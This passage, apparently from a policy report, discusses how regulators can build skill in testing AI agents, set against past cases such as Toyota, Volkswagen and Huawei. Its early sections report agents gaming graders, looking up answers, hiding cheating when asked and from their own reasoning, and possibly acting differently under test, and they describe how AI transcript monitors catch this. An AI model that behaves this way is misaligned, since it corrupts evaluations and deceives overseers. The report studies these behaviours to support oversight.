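Most benchmarks grade agents automatically, by checking for a particular answer or inspecting the state of the computer afterwards. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had marked as failures, and judged 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) to be wrong. In 16 cases the agent had done the task but the checker had rejected its answer, and in the other seven the task was broken. One task was to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. Dong and colleagues found no wrong verdicts among 24 from a benchmark of office workflows, but five among 23 from each of two others.

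Dong and colleagues looked only at failures, so their audit could not reveal undeserved passes. Zhu and colleagues found many when they examined ten popular agent benchmarks. They found flaws in the grading of seven and in the tasks of seven. One benchmark simulates an airline's customer service and includes requests the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. An agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the tasks, better than an agent built on a leading model of the time. On another benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task.

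A tester could catch the first of these faults in minutes by running an agent that does nothing. Tricks like this can be written down, and Zhu and colleagues compiled a checklist from their own experience and other people's. Applying it to CVE-Bench, a hacking benchmark then in development, cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. So a good deal of the skill in grading is not tacit, and a regulator with no experience should use such lists.

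A checklist helps less when a grade is correct but misleading. Another part of the joint exercise, which Singapore led, tested in nine languages whether agents would commit fraud or leak private information. The Canadian team noticed that both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. The Farsi transcripts were also full of failed attempts to use tools, and the team concluded that the agents were probably too clumsy in Farsi to carry out the instructions. It expects the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves.

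### Cheating

An agent can also get a good grade by cheating. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, define this as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers implemented it. They describe two kinds. In solution contamination, the agent finds the answer somewhere it should not have looked, such as a walkthrough posted online after a hacking competition. In grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic grader without doing the task.

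CAISI searched its old transcripts for examples of both. In one task from its own version of CVE-Bench, a model had to use a specific software flaw to make a server stop responding. The model instead overwhelmed the server with an endless stream of random data, and the grader recorded a success because the server had stopped responding. Agents succeeded by cheating in at least 4.8% of CAISI's transcripts from this benchmark and at least 0.3% of those from Cybench. On a set of programming tasks, they succeeded by looking up the answer in at least 0.1% of transcripts and by gaming the grader in at least 0.2%. CAISI may have missed some cases, and failed attempts to cheat were much more common.

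Such rare cheating hardly changes an average score. It matters more when a regulator wants to know whether an agent can do something dangerous at all, because a single success may decide the answer.

Later models tried to cheat more often than CAISI's figures might suggest. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) reports that every model it checked for cheating on hacking tests tried to cheat. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports that there were five models, each run 475 times, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for one of them. These figures are not comparable with CAISI's percentages, which count only successful attempts.

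UK AISI asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. The models did not reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that a model writes while it works was also unreliable, because models often cheated without mentioning it there. A person or an automated tool therefore has to read the record of what the agent did.

### Reading transcripts and writing the report

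Testing an AI agent is hard because there is so much to read. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts, many of them dozens of pages long. The researchers were looking for faulty tools, refusals to do the task and characteristic ways of failing. A standard can require testers to "review transcripts", but it can't easily specify how many to read or what should make a reader stop and look more closely. The usual sign that a review was too light is a result nobody can explain, such as an easy task that the agent never solves.

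Most of what the tester learns in this way never reaches the report. In a small example from the joint exercise, the results show that raising the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's output is) made Model E worse and didn't affect Model F. The summary of recommendations at the end swaps the two models. The general advice to tune the setting for each model still holds, but a regulator who used only the summary to set up a test of Model E would get the setting wrong.

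Some reports also omit settings that change what the test measures. CAISI had been running the set of programming tasks with internet access, while other testers ran them offline. The access let some agents look up how the real programmers had fixed the bug. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* (2025), its staff discovered the difference by reading transcripts that the other testers had posted. The benchmark's documentation didn't clearly specify whether agents should have internet access. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline and limits internet access in its hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved sites.

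CAISI's old instructions to agents were also unclear. In CVE-Bench, it had told agents not to look up more details about the flaw, although its staff thought it reasonable for an agent to download and study the program's source code, as a human researcher would. In Cybench, it had never told agents not to search for the answers. CAISI rewrote both sets of rules after seeing agents break or misread them. A regulator could copy the new rules, but would not know from the text alone which words had caused problems.

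A regulator who has to rely on other people's reports should ask for a sample of transcripts, the full settings and an account of how the testers looked for cheating. CAISI recommends that testers share these.

### How fast the skill goes out of date

METR measures agents by their time horizon. A one-hour time horizon means an agent succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, estimated in March 2026 that its existing tasks were nearly too easy for the best models. The newest model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of those it had guessed how long a person would take. Cotra doubted that colleagues could make new software tasks hard enough to measure the best agents through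 the end of the year.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR in November that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would probably take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. METR's original measurements showed time horizons doubling every four months. At that rate, tasks that are the right length now would be about eight times too short a year later. Longer tasks also cost more to make, because somebody has to do them to find out how long they take.

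METR also added more open-ended tasks, which a program can't grade. In one, models had to design new tests of AI for METR's researchers to score. Grading such work requires knowing what a good test looks like, which takes more expertise than having a program check for a flag.

Testers' assumptions about safety go out of date as well. UK AISI says giving agents open internet access was an acceptable risk with earlier models, and that it did not reconsider this quickly enough as models improved. The people who made that mistake were testing agents all the time. An official who had tested agents two years earlier and then moved to a policy job would be even less likely to notice that the assumption no longer held.

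Some of the skill ages more slowly. The joint exercise found that 2.5 million tokens were more than enough for two models in 2025. That figure probably doesn't apply to agents that work on tasks lasting a day, but the method used to find it, raising the limit until extra tokens stop helping, still works. Grading faults also persist. In 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, was passing wrong answers because of how it compared text. A year later, an audit by Dong and colleagues found that it was rejecting right answers for much the same reason. Testers who have learned to distrust surprising scores and check that the task is solvable will probably find those habits useful for years, but they'll need regular practice with current agents to know which scores are surprising.

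### How far AI can do the reading

AI tools now do much of the first reading of transcripts. CAISI's tool gives each transcript to several AI models, which flag possible cheating and cite the messages a person should check. CAISI staff began with models that flagged far too much, because they worried more about missing a case than about false alarms. They then reviewed the flagged cases by hand and refined the instructions. The tool became more reliable when they gave it the intended solution to each task, the agent's pass-or-fail result, and examples of what did and did not count as cheating. When two models gave different answers, the staff often found that their own rule was unclear.

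The tool could search a large archive that nobody had time to read, and it found cheating CAISI had not noticed when it ran the tests. But nearly everything that made it work came from people who had read transcripts, and they also confirmed by hand every successful case of cheating CAISI reported. UK AISI uses a similar combination. Its researchers tested their AI monitor against examples of cheating they had found themselves, to estimate how much it missed.

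New teams can increasingly learn this practical knowledge from others instead of discovering it themselves. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a paper by CAISI, UK AISI and other testers on how to build and check such a tool. It also describes Inspect Scout, free software that UK AISI developed for the purpose. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) includes a rubric that AI readers can use to distinguish an agent's mistake from a faulty task. Under the rubric, the task is at fault if most competent programmers who followed the instructions would fail the test, even if the agent also made mistakes.

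The team may not be able to rely on the answers. In the joint exercise, two AI judges assessed whether an agent had behaved safely. Depending on the language, one disagreed with people in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. They were usually too lenient. One judge classified a result as an outright refusal even though it had noted that the agent started on the harmful task. In Dong and colleagues' audit, two AI readers from different companies disagreed about the verdict or the type of failure in 74 of 150 cases. Some of this disagreement reflects hard cases, since the human annotators in the joint exercise also disagreed about what counted as harm. Current models are better than the judges of 2025, but the agents they have to check are also better, and UK AISI expects that its present methods of catching cheating may become less effective.

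AI seems further from replacing human testers in designing tests. Models have designed evaluations for METR, but its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. This may change quickly, as much else in AI has.

For now, AI readers probably let a few experienced testers do work that would otherwise take dozens of people. They are much less useful to an agency without experienced testers. Such an agency could install the same software and get a list of suspicious transcripts, but it would have no examples of its own to check the list against. It could not tell whether a short list meant that the agent had behaved well or that the software had missed most of the cheating.

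## Regulators that test products in their own laboratories

An agency can get experienced testers by running its own laboratory. Its staff then measure products themselves instead of reading the manufacturer's measurements, and they learn from their own botched tests which results to distrust. Because they have run the tests, they can also tell a company when its explanation does not fit the results and which files are missing.

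Laboratories are expensive, and the people who can run them can often earn more in industry. Firms may learn to design for the regulator's standard test rather than for ordinary use. The public also takes a government verdict seriously even if the tests behind it were narrow. Regulators of cars, gambling machines and telephone networks have run into all of these problems.

### Toyota's accelerators

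Between 2000 and 2010, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, received about 2,600 complaints of Toyota cars accelerating when the driver did not want them to. Some people suspected the cars' electronics. Starting with the 2002 model year, Toyota had used sensors, a motor and software in the Camry, instead of a mechanical link, to connect the accelerator pedal to the throttle, the valve that lets air into the engine.

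NHTSA had a vehicle test centre in Ohio, but it lacked people who understood car software. In February 2010 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce (2010) wrote to the transport secretary, Ray LaHood, that NHTSA had said it employed no electrical or software engineers. LaHood told Congress that NHTSA had 125 engineers, some with electrical expertise, according to WardsAuto's *DOT’s LaHood Grilled by Congress on NHTSA Abilities, Toyota*. Both accounts may be accurate, because a mechanical engineer who knows some electronics still can't audit an engine computer.

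The committee described how this shortage affected NHTSA's 2004 investigation of Toyota's electronics, its only one up to then. Before a technical meeting, the lead investigator told Toyota that it could "supplement or disregard" some items on the agenda because "I'm not very knowledgeable on this system." Toyota demonstrated the system's safeguards in June, and NHTSA closed the case four weeks later. The committee found no sign in the records that anyone at the agency had consulted an electronics expert or critically examined Toyota's claims. NHTSA could have hired such experts on contract but did not.

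In March 2010, after hearings in Congress, NHTSA brought in NASA. The search for flaws lasted until January 2011. NHTSA's head, David Strickland, had told Congress in May 2010 that he hoped to finish by the end of August but that the work was slow, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Update on Toyota and NHTSA'S Response* (2010).

More than 30 specialists took part, including experts in software, electronics, radio interference and human error. NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011) states that they had unrestricted access to the design, the source code and Toyota's engineers. The software team worked for four months at Toyota-supported sites in California, partly through an interpreter. They used automated tools to check more than 280,000 lines of code, built models of how the throttle control should behave, and compared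 these with real cars.

Other engineers exposed six cars, bought from owners who had complained, to radio fields far stronger than certification requires. Some engines slowed or stalled, but none of the throttles opened. The engineers also took apart a faulty accelerator pedal and found a "tin whisker", a hair-like crystal of tin that had grown between two contacts and partly short-circuited them. If a specific second fault had occurred in the same pedal, the throttle could in theory have opened wide without triggering an error code.

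NASA could check warranty records for signs that pairs of matching pedal faults were causing crashes. Such pairs should be much rarer than single faults, which usually leave an error code. If the pairs were causing crashes, garages should have been replacing large numbers of pedals with single faults. The records showed no such pattern.

The other theoretical cause was a software error that opened the throttle without being detected by the car's monitoring system. NASA found no such error. It concluded that the electronics were not a likely cause of the large throttle openings that drivers had reported, but added that the lack of proof "does not mean it could not occur".

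NHTSA's own staff contributed a good deal of the evidence. They investigated 58 crashes using data recorders in the cars, and attributed 39 to drivers pressing the wrong pedal. The National Research Council's *Review of National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Initiatives on Unintended Acceleration* reports that in 29 of the 39, the recorder showed no braking at all. The agency also obtained 20 Camrys and showed that their brakes could overcome a wide-open throttle if the car had started from a low speed. Much of this was physical testing that NHTSA already knew how to do, but it needed NASA for the electronics.

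The public announcement was less cautious than NASA had been. The U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) still has LaHood's 2011 statement on its website: "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." NASA had said only that it found no evidence of such a cause. An agency with its own software engineers might have had someone to object to the stronger claim.

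A committee of 16 experts then reviewed the affair in the National Research Council's *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*. It judged that NHTSA had been right to close the case, but found it "troubling" that the agency could not answer the questions convincingly without NASA. Throttle controls were simple compared with the electronics that carmakers were about to introduce. The committee still did not want NHTSA to employ every kind of specialist, which one member called "unrealistic" in a statement reproduced by the blog Osceola Garage (2012). It wanted the agency to be able to detect defects, judge possible causes and remedies with confidence, and know when to call for outside help. This seems a sensible minimum for an agency that will always have to borrow some expertise.

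### The dispute over Toyota's code

In 2013 an Oklahoma jury heard a case about a Camry crash that had killed one woman and seriously injured another. Michael Barr, a software expert for the plaintiffs, had spent about 18 months examining Toyota's code with three colleagues from his firm. In his trial slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, he argued that NASA had worked from wrong information.

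NASA listed memory that automatically corrects small errors among the car's defences, but Barr found that the main processor's memory had no such protection. Toyota had told NASA that the software used 41% of its stack, a part of memory for temporary data, but Barr calculated 94%. A program that overfills its stack can overwrite other data, such as the throttle setting. NASA also never received the source code for a second chip that monitored the main processor. Koopman (2014), another expert for the plaintiffs, also blamed a tight timetable and limited information for what NASA missed.

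Barr theorized that corrupted memory could stop one of the 24 small programs meant to run continuously in the engine computer. If the program that read the accelerator pedal stopped, the throttle could stick open, and most of the safeguards would fail too because they were part of the same program. In a test with this program stopped, a car set to cruise at 68 miles an hour sped up past 90, and no safeguard acted for 30 seconds.

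The jury found against Toyota, which settled before the jurors could decide on punitive damages. The verdict does not establish that software caused the crash. Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a consultancy critical of Toyota, quotes a plaintiffs' lawyer as saying that the verdict rested partly on skid marks, which suggested that the driver had been braking. Barr acknowledged that he could not identify the specific defect with certainty, and explained that restarting the car erases the evidence. It seems fair to say that the experts found plausible ways for the software to cause acceleration but nothing that tied them to this crash, a summary that a contributor to the SystemSafety mailing list posed as a question in *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*.

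Whether Toyota's electronics ever caused a crash is still in dispute, and the recorder data suggest that most of the crashes NHTSA studied had a more ordinary cause. Barr was working for one side of a lawsuit, but his finding about the memory is still damaging because it concerns a basic fact about the hardware that NASA got wrong. According to Koopman, NASA apparently took Toyota's word for it. The National Research Council's committee published its endorsement before this evidence came out in court.

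NASA's team was highly skilled, but it had only four months with the code, compared with 18 for Barr's team, and it relied on the company it was investigating for some points. METR's investigators faced a similar difficulty at OpenAI, where they obtained a fuller set of transcripts only because they had noticed gaps in the first. A regulator that borrows experts should give them time to check the company's factual answers, starting with the ones that make the product look safe.

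### Volkswagen and the predictable test

Unlike NHTSA, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had an emissions laboratory, staff who knew how to measure exhaust gases, and a detailed, mandatory test for every new model, which Volkswagen's diesel cars passed for years.

Volkswagen had installed software that recognised when a car was being tested and turned the emissions controls on fully only during the test. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. The first public accusation, in September 2015, concerned about 482,000 cars sold in the United States since 2008, as Electronic Design's *EPA alleges carmaker used software to circumvent emissions testing* reported. Volkswagen reportedly put the software in about 11 million cars worldwide.

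Volkswagen's software could easily detect the test. The EPA tests cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published sequence of speeds so that all manufacturers are treated alike. According to the agency's notice of violation to Volkswagen, the software monitored the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. A car that speeds up and slows down in exactly the prescribed pattern while nobody turns the wheel is almost certainly on rollers.

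Researchers at West Virginia University, working with the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, exposed the gap in 2014 by measuring emissions on the road. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* notes that emissions were high in both older cars and newer ones that cleaned their exhaust differently. A single faulty component was therefore unlikely to be the cause.

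The researchers had shown that something was wrong but had not identified the problem. The California Air Resources Board, a regulator with its own laboratory, investigated with the EPA. According to the notice of violation, Volkswagen first blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a repair. The board's engineers tested repaired cars in the laboratory and on the road and found that the repair had made little difference. They then varied their tests to find out why the cars performed so badly and why the cars' diagnostic systems had not detected it.

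Unlike the university researchers, the two agencies could also refuse to approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models, and they did so until the company explained the results. In September 2015 Volkswagen admitted that the cars contained a "defeat device", according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. California's laboratory had made it hard for Volkswagen to keep giving innocent explanations, and the company risked losing the next year's sales if it didn't explain the results.

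The EPA's laboratory readings were correct, but the manufacturer could predict the test, so more skill in measuring exhaust gas would not have helped the agency much. The university researchers found the problem because they measured the cars under conditions that the software was not designed to recognize as a test.

Tests of AI agents have the same weakness, and it may be harder to fix. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the defeat device deliberately, but an AI model can learn, without anyone intending it, to behave differently when a situation resembles a test, and its developer may not know. A regulator still needs some fixed tests to compare products fairly and follow them over time. But it should also run tests that the company has not seen, through an ordinary customer's account, and compare the results with records of what the agent does in real use. Any large difference is worth investigating,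 even if the agent passed the official test.

### Nevada's gambling machines

Nevada is a useful case because its state laboratory examined software directly and the state later gave up much of this work. Casinos pay taxes on what they win, so Nevada wants slot machines to be fair to players and profitable for the house. Before a new machine reached a casino, engineers at the Nevada Gaming Control Board checked that it chose outcomes at random and paid jackpots at the stated rate. Vegas Inc's *Nevada’s outsourcing of slot testing likely to benefit manufacturers* describes how the board's mathematicians also checked the odds of table games.

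Nevada changed its law in 2011, with support from the industry and the state's chief gambling regulator, to allow private laboratories to do this testing. The board stopped doing pre-approval tests in July 2012, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Nevada gaming regulator to outsource testing* (2012). One of its reasons was that private laboratories could adjust their staffing more easily. Staffing is a problem for any government laboratory whose workload rises and falls with an industry's new products.

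Manufacturers now choose and pay the laboratory. BMM, a testing company that stood to gain from the change, reported on its website that the board's technology staff would set standards for games and audit the private laboratories. The arrangement resembles the regulatory markets that Gillian Hadfield has proposed for AI, except that the state still makes the final decision on each machine. After a private laboratory certifies a machine, the board's technology division reviews the file and can ask questions. The machine must also complete a field trial, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *A Fast Track for New Gaming Devices in Nevada*.

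The Nevada Gaming Control Board has kept the power to inspect gambling products itself. The State of Nevada's *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022) allow the board to inspect any gambling machine that a casino offers for play, and cashless betting systems and online gambling systems at any time while they are in use. The board can charge manufacturers up to the actual cost of inspections. Its *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* set hourly charges as of March 2026, so it has not left inspection entirely to others. It can also require a manufacturer to supply special equipment or pay for an independent expert.

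As in Hadfield's scheme, the weak point is that a manufacturer chooses its own examiner, so much depends on whether the state's auditors would notice a lenient one. When the change took effect, those auditors had tested machines themselves. Their successors may never have, and the board would then be supervising work that none of its staff had done. The board could slow this loss of skill by carrying out occasional inspections.

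Other states still do their own testing. Michigan's laboratory has five engineers to check the machines for Detroit's three casinos, according to GGB News' *All's Quiet in Michigan Gaming Lab*. They can extract the numbers a machine's random number generator produces and run statistical tests on them. Five people can manage this because they only have to check whether a slot machine's results match its stated odds.

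### The centre that examined Huawei's equipment

British telephone companies bought much of their equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the British government worried that this could endanger national security. Huawei agreed to pay for a laboratory in Britain, the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), where security specialists examined its products and source code. The head of the government's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the laboratory's oversight board, according to Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*. The agency also reviewed the technical competence of the laboratory's staff.

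Because Huawei pays the laboratory's staff, they might go easy on the company. According to Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report*, the accountants Ernst & Young audited the laboratory's independence from Huawei's headquarters and found no major concern, and the government's review found that the laboratory's technical capability had improved in 2019. The laboratory's own findings are the best evidence of its independence.

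The HCSEC Oversight Board's *2016 Annual Report* (2016) concluded that the laboratory had done enough to control any risks to national security from Huawei's equipment. Two years later, the board could offer "only limited assurance" of this in its *2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18. The board attributed the change to problems that the laboratory had uncovered by doing its job properly.

The problems were mostly poor engineering. Li and Soo report in *UK chides Huawei equipment security flaws, rules out Chinese state* that in 2019 the board found worrying faults in how Huawei developed software but did not attribute them to interference by the Chinese state. The laboratory also struggled to confirm that the source code it inspected was the same code that ran in British networks. When it could not confirm this, a clean inspection gave little information about the equipment in use.

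Finding faults did not get them fixed. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported no material progress in 2018 on the issues it had raised the year before. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) reported limited progress in 2019 and again gave only limited assurance. The same report described a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to Converge Digest's *UK's Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation*. Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear* reported that in 2021 the board credited Huawei with considerable progress in some areas but found "no overall improvement" in the quality of its software engineering and security over three years.

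In July 2020, the government announced that telephone companies must remove Huawei's equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. New American sanctions that threatened Huawei's supply of chips prompted the decision. The laboratory's findings had not led to such a ban in the previous two years.

HCSEC probably did as well as a laboratory of this kind could. It had continuing access to one company's code and enough technical skill to find serious faults, and it published criticism of that company even though the company funded it. But the board could only advise the government, and ministers also had to consider other things, such as the cost of replacing the equipment. The board honestly reported that it could give only "limited assurance", and ministers had to decide how much risk to accept.

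### Cost, staffing and independence

| Case | Who tested | Who paid | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | NASA specialists and NHTSA staff | NHTSA, with NASA later bearing part of the cost | Reliance on Toyota's answers |
| Volkswagen | EPA and California staff, after university researchers raised the alarm | The government, for the agencies' own tests | A predictable official test |
| Nevada since 2012 | Private laboratories, with state staff auditing them | Manufacturers | Manufacturers choose their own laboratory |
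| Huawei | HCSEC's security specialists | Huawei | Years of findings with little improvement |

Huawei's funding did not make HCSEC lenient. Who pays the testers may matter less than who chooses them and who can take the work away from them. Huawei could not switch to a friendlier laboratory and still satisfy the British government, whereas a slot machine maker in Nevada can choose among registered laboratories. Two cases from different industries can't settle the point, but they suggest that AI companies could pay for government testing through fees, provided the regulator assigns the testers.

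A small team can examine a product's software. NASA's team had just over 30 specialists, and Barr's team of four, which had much more time, found important errors in NASA's information. But examining agents can take much more computing power than reading code or testing car pedals, and METR's investigators relied on OpenAI for it. A small agency might be able to afford the staff for an agent laboratory and still depend on AI companies for computing power.

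Owning a laboratory was a poor predictor of how much a regulator knew. NHTSA owned a test centre but could not assess the part of the car in question. The EPA had the right skills for its test, but the test did not show what happened on the road. The California engineers did best, probably because they could change their methods after a surprising result and their agency could withhold approval until it got an explanation.

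### What carries over to AI agents

Nevada's board inspects modifications to approved machines as well as new machines, which works if changes are occasional. But the maker of an AI agent may change its model, instructions or tools several times a month. If each change needed a laboratory certificate and a field trial, the regulator would either block most updates or start approving them unexamined. It would make more sense to require a new test only when a change could plausibly alter the risk, such as giving the agent access to payments or letting it run overnight without supervision. The regulator would need staff with experience of agents to judge which changes those are.

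Agents also have no equivalent of a slot machine's stated odds. An engineer in Michigan can compare a machine's results with those odds, but nobody can list in advance all the acceptable replies for an agent that answers a company's email, let alone how often each should occur. NASA could read the instructions that controlled Toyota's throttle, and a regulator can read an agent's harness in the same way. But most of the agent's behaviour comes from the model, and a reader cannot work out what the model will do from its billions of numerical settings.

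A single central test is less informative for agents than for cars because agent deployments differ more. Every 2005 Camry with the same engine ran much the same software, so what NASA learned from one copy of the code applied to thousands of cars. But one bank may give an agent read-only access to accounts while another lets the same agent move money. A central laboratory can test the model with a few typical harnesses, but it can't test every customer's version, so the bank or its regulator has to test the agent with the permissions it will have.

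Other lessons apply to agents almost unchanged. Regulators can buy access to agents as ordinary customers, much as investigators bought cars from Toyota owners. They can ask for the same right Nevada has to inspect a system while it is in use, which for agents would mean access to logs and transcripts as well as to a test version. HCSEC had trouble matching source code to equipment, and testers of agents face a similar problem. Companies may give official testers a special version of a model, for example with the misuse filters off, so testers need to know exactly how it differs from the one customers use.

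Speed may be the biggest difference between testing cars and testing AI agents. NASA took ten months to study a car that was already five years old, and the results still mattered because many people were driving it. In ten months, a company may replace an AI agent several times. A regulator that borrowed a team after a scandal, as NHTSA did, would often get a careful report on an agent that nobody uses any more. Outside specialists can still help with unusual problems, but a regulator that wants to test current agents needs at least a small permanent team, with working tools and access agreed in advance.

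## Whether experienced inspectors find more

Most regulators rely more on inspectors than on laboratories. The inspectors visit companies and look for problems. If practice improves judgment, experienced inspectors should notice things that newcomers miss. But "experience" can mean courses taken, inspections done or earlier work in the industry. An agency can give its own staff courses and inspections, but it usually has to hire people who already have industry experience. Those people may want to go back to the industry.

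Three groups of researchers have tested the effect of experience on large sets of inspection records. In *Exploring the Information Asymmetry Gap*, Macher, Mayo and Nickerson studied 14,162 inspections of drug factories by 783 investigators from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1990 and 2003. They examined what made an inspection more likely to end in "official action indicated", the FDA's worst result, which most often leads to a recall. The paper is a draft of *Regulator Heterogeneity and Endogenous Efforts to Close the Information Asymmetry Gap* (2011), which reaches the same broad conclusions. The figures below come from the draft.

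*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) uses data from 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. A private company did the audits between 2004 and 2009, checking for problems such as child labour, unpaid wages and blocked fire exits. The auditors recorded an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) matched 4,767 FDA inspections of medical device plants with 2,863 recalls of products from those plants to study product quality after inspections.

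| Study | Training | Practice in inspecting | Earlier work in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macher and colleagues | FDA courses | Inspections in each of the previous two years | No measure |
| Short and colleagues | In-house courses and degrees | Years at the auditing company | No measure |
| Ball and colleagues | No measure | Earlier visits to the same plant and to other plants | No measure |

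The empty last column is a serious gap, because many people who want "hands-on" regulators mean regulators who have worked in the industry. We can't tell from these studies whether someone who used to build AI agents would be better at inspecting them.

### Practice and forgetting

The result of a drug inspection depended a good deal on the investigator. Macher and colleagues found that 18% of the investigators they could compare differed significantly from the average, after accounting for the type of product, the plant and its record. One was 44 percentage points more likely than average to report a problem that needed official action.

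Some of the differences came from recent practice. An investigator who had done ten inspections in the past year was 20 percentage points more likely to report such a problem than one who had done five. For an investigator who had done 15, the difference was 24 points. Inspections from the year before that generally made no significant difference, which Macher and colleagues suggest may be due to forgetting. The effect of recent practice could partly reflect the FDA sending its busiest investigators to the most worrying plants, but this probably doesn't explain all of it, because the effect remained when the researchers controlled for the plants that the FDA inspected most often.

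Short and colleagues compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories can't explain their results. Teams found more violations the longer their longest-serving member had been with the company, but the gain shrank with each year. The rounded coefficients are 0.07 for years of tenure and −0.004 for years squared. Going from one year to five raises the expected number of violations found by about 20% (e^(0.07×4 − 0.004×24) ≈ 1.2). Going from five years to nine adds only about 6% more, and the curve peaks at around nine years. The estimates for long careers are uncertain because most auditors were young and the researchers counted only years at this company.

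Managers at auditing companies told Short and colleagues that experience teaches "tricks of the trade", such as how to tell that a factory employs children when none are there during the audit. Noticing from a transcript that a file is missing is a similar skill. But experience can also lead inspectors to record fewer violations. According to earlier research that Short and colleagues cite, new government inspectors tend to apply the rules strictly because they lack the confidence to judge which violations are dangerous.

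### What courses change

Training had a clearer effect than education in the factory audits. A team whose best-trained member had taken nine of the company's courses recorded about one more violation per audit than a team whose best-trained member had taken two. The courses taught practical skills such as spotting a falsified payroll. Having someone with a graduate degree on the team made no significant difference.

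The FDA's courses had mixed effects. Investigators who had taken the course on sterilisation were about 26 percentage points more likely to report a problem needing official action, while those who had taken the course on manufacturing active ingredients were about 33 points less likely. There was weaker evidence of a 22-point drop after the course on pre-approval inspections. Macher and colleagues connect the increase with the importance the FDA attaches to sterility, but do not explain the drops. Perhaps investigators who understood the process better were better at recognising harmless oddities, or perhaps the FDA sent them to better plants.

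A good course on AI agents could also lead an official to report more problems or fewer. It might teach them to notice when an agent has falsified its record, and to stop treating every failed tool call as an attack.

### Returning to the same company

Inspectors can find fewer violations at a company they already know. Short and colleagues found that audit teams recorded 4% fewer violations when any member had audited the factory before, which would take the average from 6.5 to 6.2. This estimate already accounts for factories improving with each successive audit, whoever carried it out, so the effect of familiarity looks real, though small.

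Who paid for the audit mattered twice as much. Auditors recorded 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid than when the brand did, even though the brand nearly always chose which factories to audit and who would pay. This is some evidence against the idea, drawn from the Huawei laboratory, that a company paying for testing does little harm as long as someone else controls it.

In the medical device study, a plant's inspection result predicted its later recalls. Plants that needed no action had a recall rate roughly 30% lower than plants that needed official action, according to Ball and colleagues' online appendix. The results became less reliable as the same investigator kept returning. Ball said in *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations*, a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, that inspection results were highly predictive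 only on an investigator's first visit.

Compared with an investigator's first visit to a plant, the recall rate was also 21% higher after the second visit and 57% higher after the third. The 57% figure is much less certain, since the data include 1,285 second visits but only 171 third visits.

A plant's previous inspection result did not predict whether it got a familiar investigator, which suggests the FDA was not sending the same person back to plants because they were already in trouble. The pattern also held when the researchers looked only at routine inspections. Plants with the riskiest kinds of device saw the same investigator more often, but the researchers allowed for this.

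Investigators who returned to a plant called for official action about as often as on a first visit, yet more recalls followed. Siemsen suggests in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that familiarity may let the plant relax its standards. Another possibility is that investigators kept checking the same things while new problems appeared elsewhere.

The most useful result for a regulator is in the appendix and concerns investigators returning to a plant they had inspected before. In 73% of these return visits, the investigator had also done the plant's previous inspection, and each such visit was associated with a recall rate about 22% higher. When someone else had inspected the plant in between, each return visit was associated with a rate about 40% lower. There were only 423 visits of this second kind, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that knowing a plant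 may be an advantage as long as other people also inspect it.

Ball and colleagues propose rotating investigators for this reason. They estimate that rotation could prevent 100 recalls a year, a fall of 20%, according to an article in Design World's *Study* (2017). This is a projection from the statistical model, and the FDA would have to try rotation to test it. Rotation would also have a drawback. Macher and colleagues report that the FDA already tried to vary who inspected which drug plant, and that manufacturers found the results inconsistent. Some avoided improving a process that one investigator had approved because they feared the next would object to the new version.

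### Why more violations need not mean more safety

Two of the three studies measure what inspectors report, and it is tempting to treat a longer list of violations as a better inspection. The number on the list is roughly

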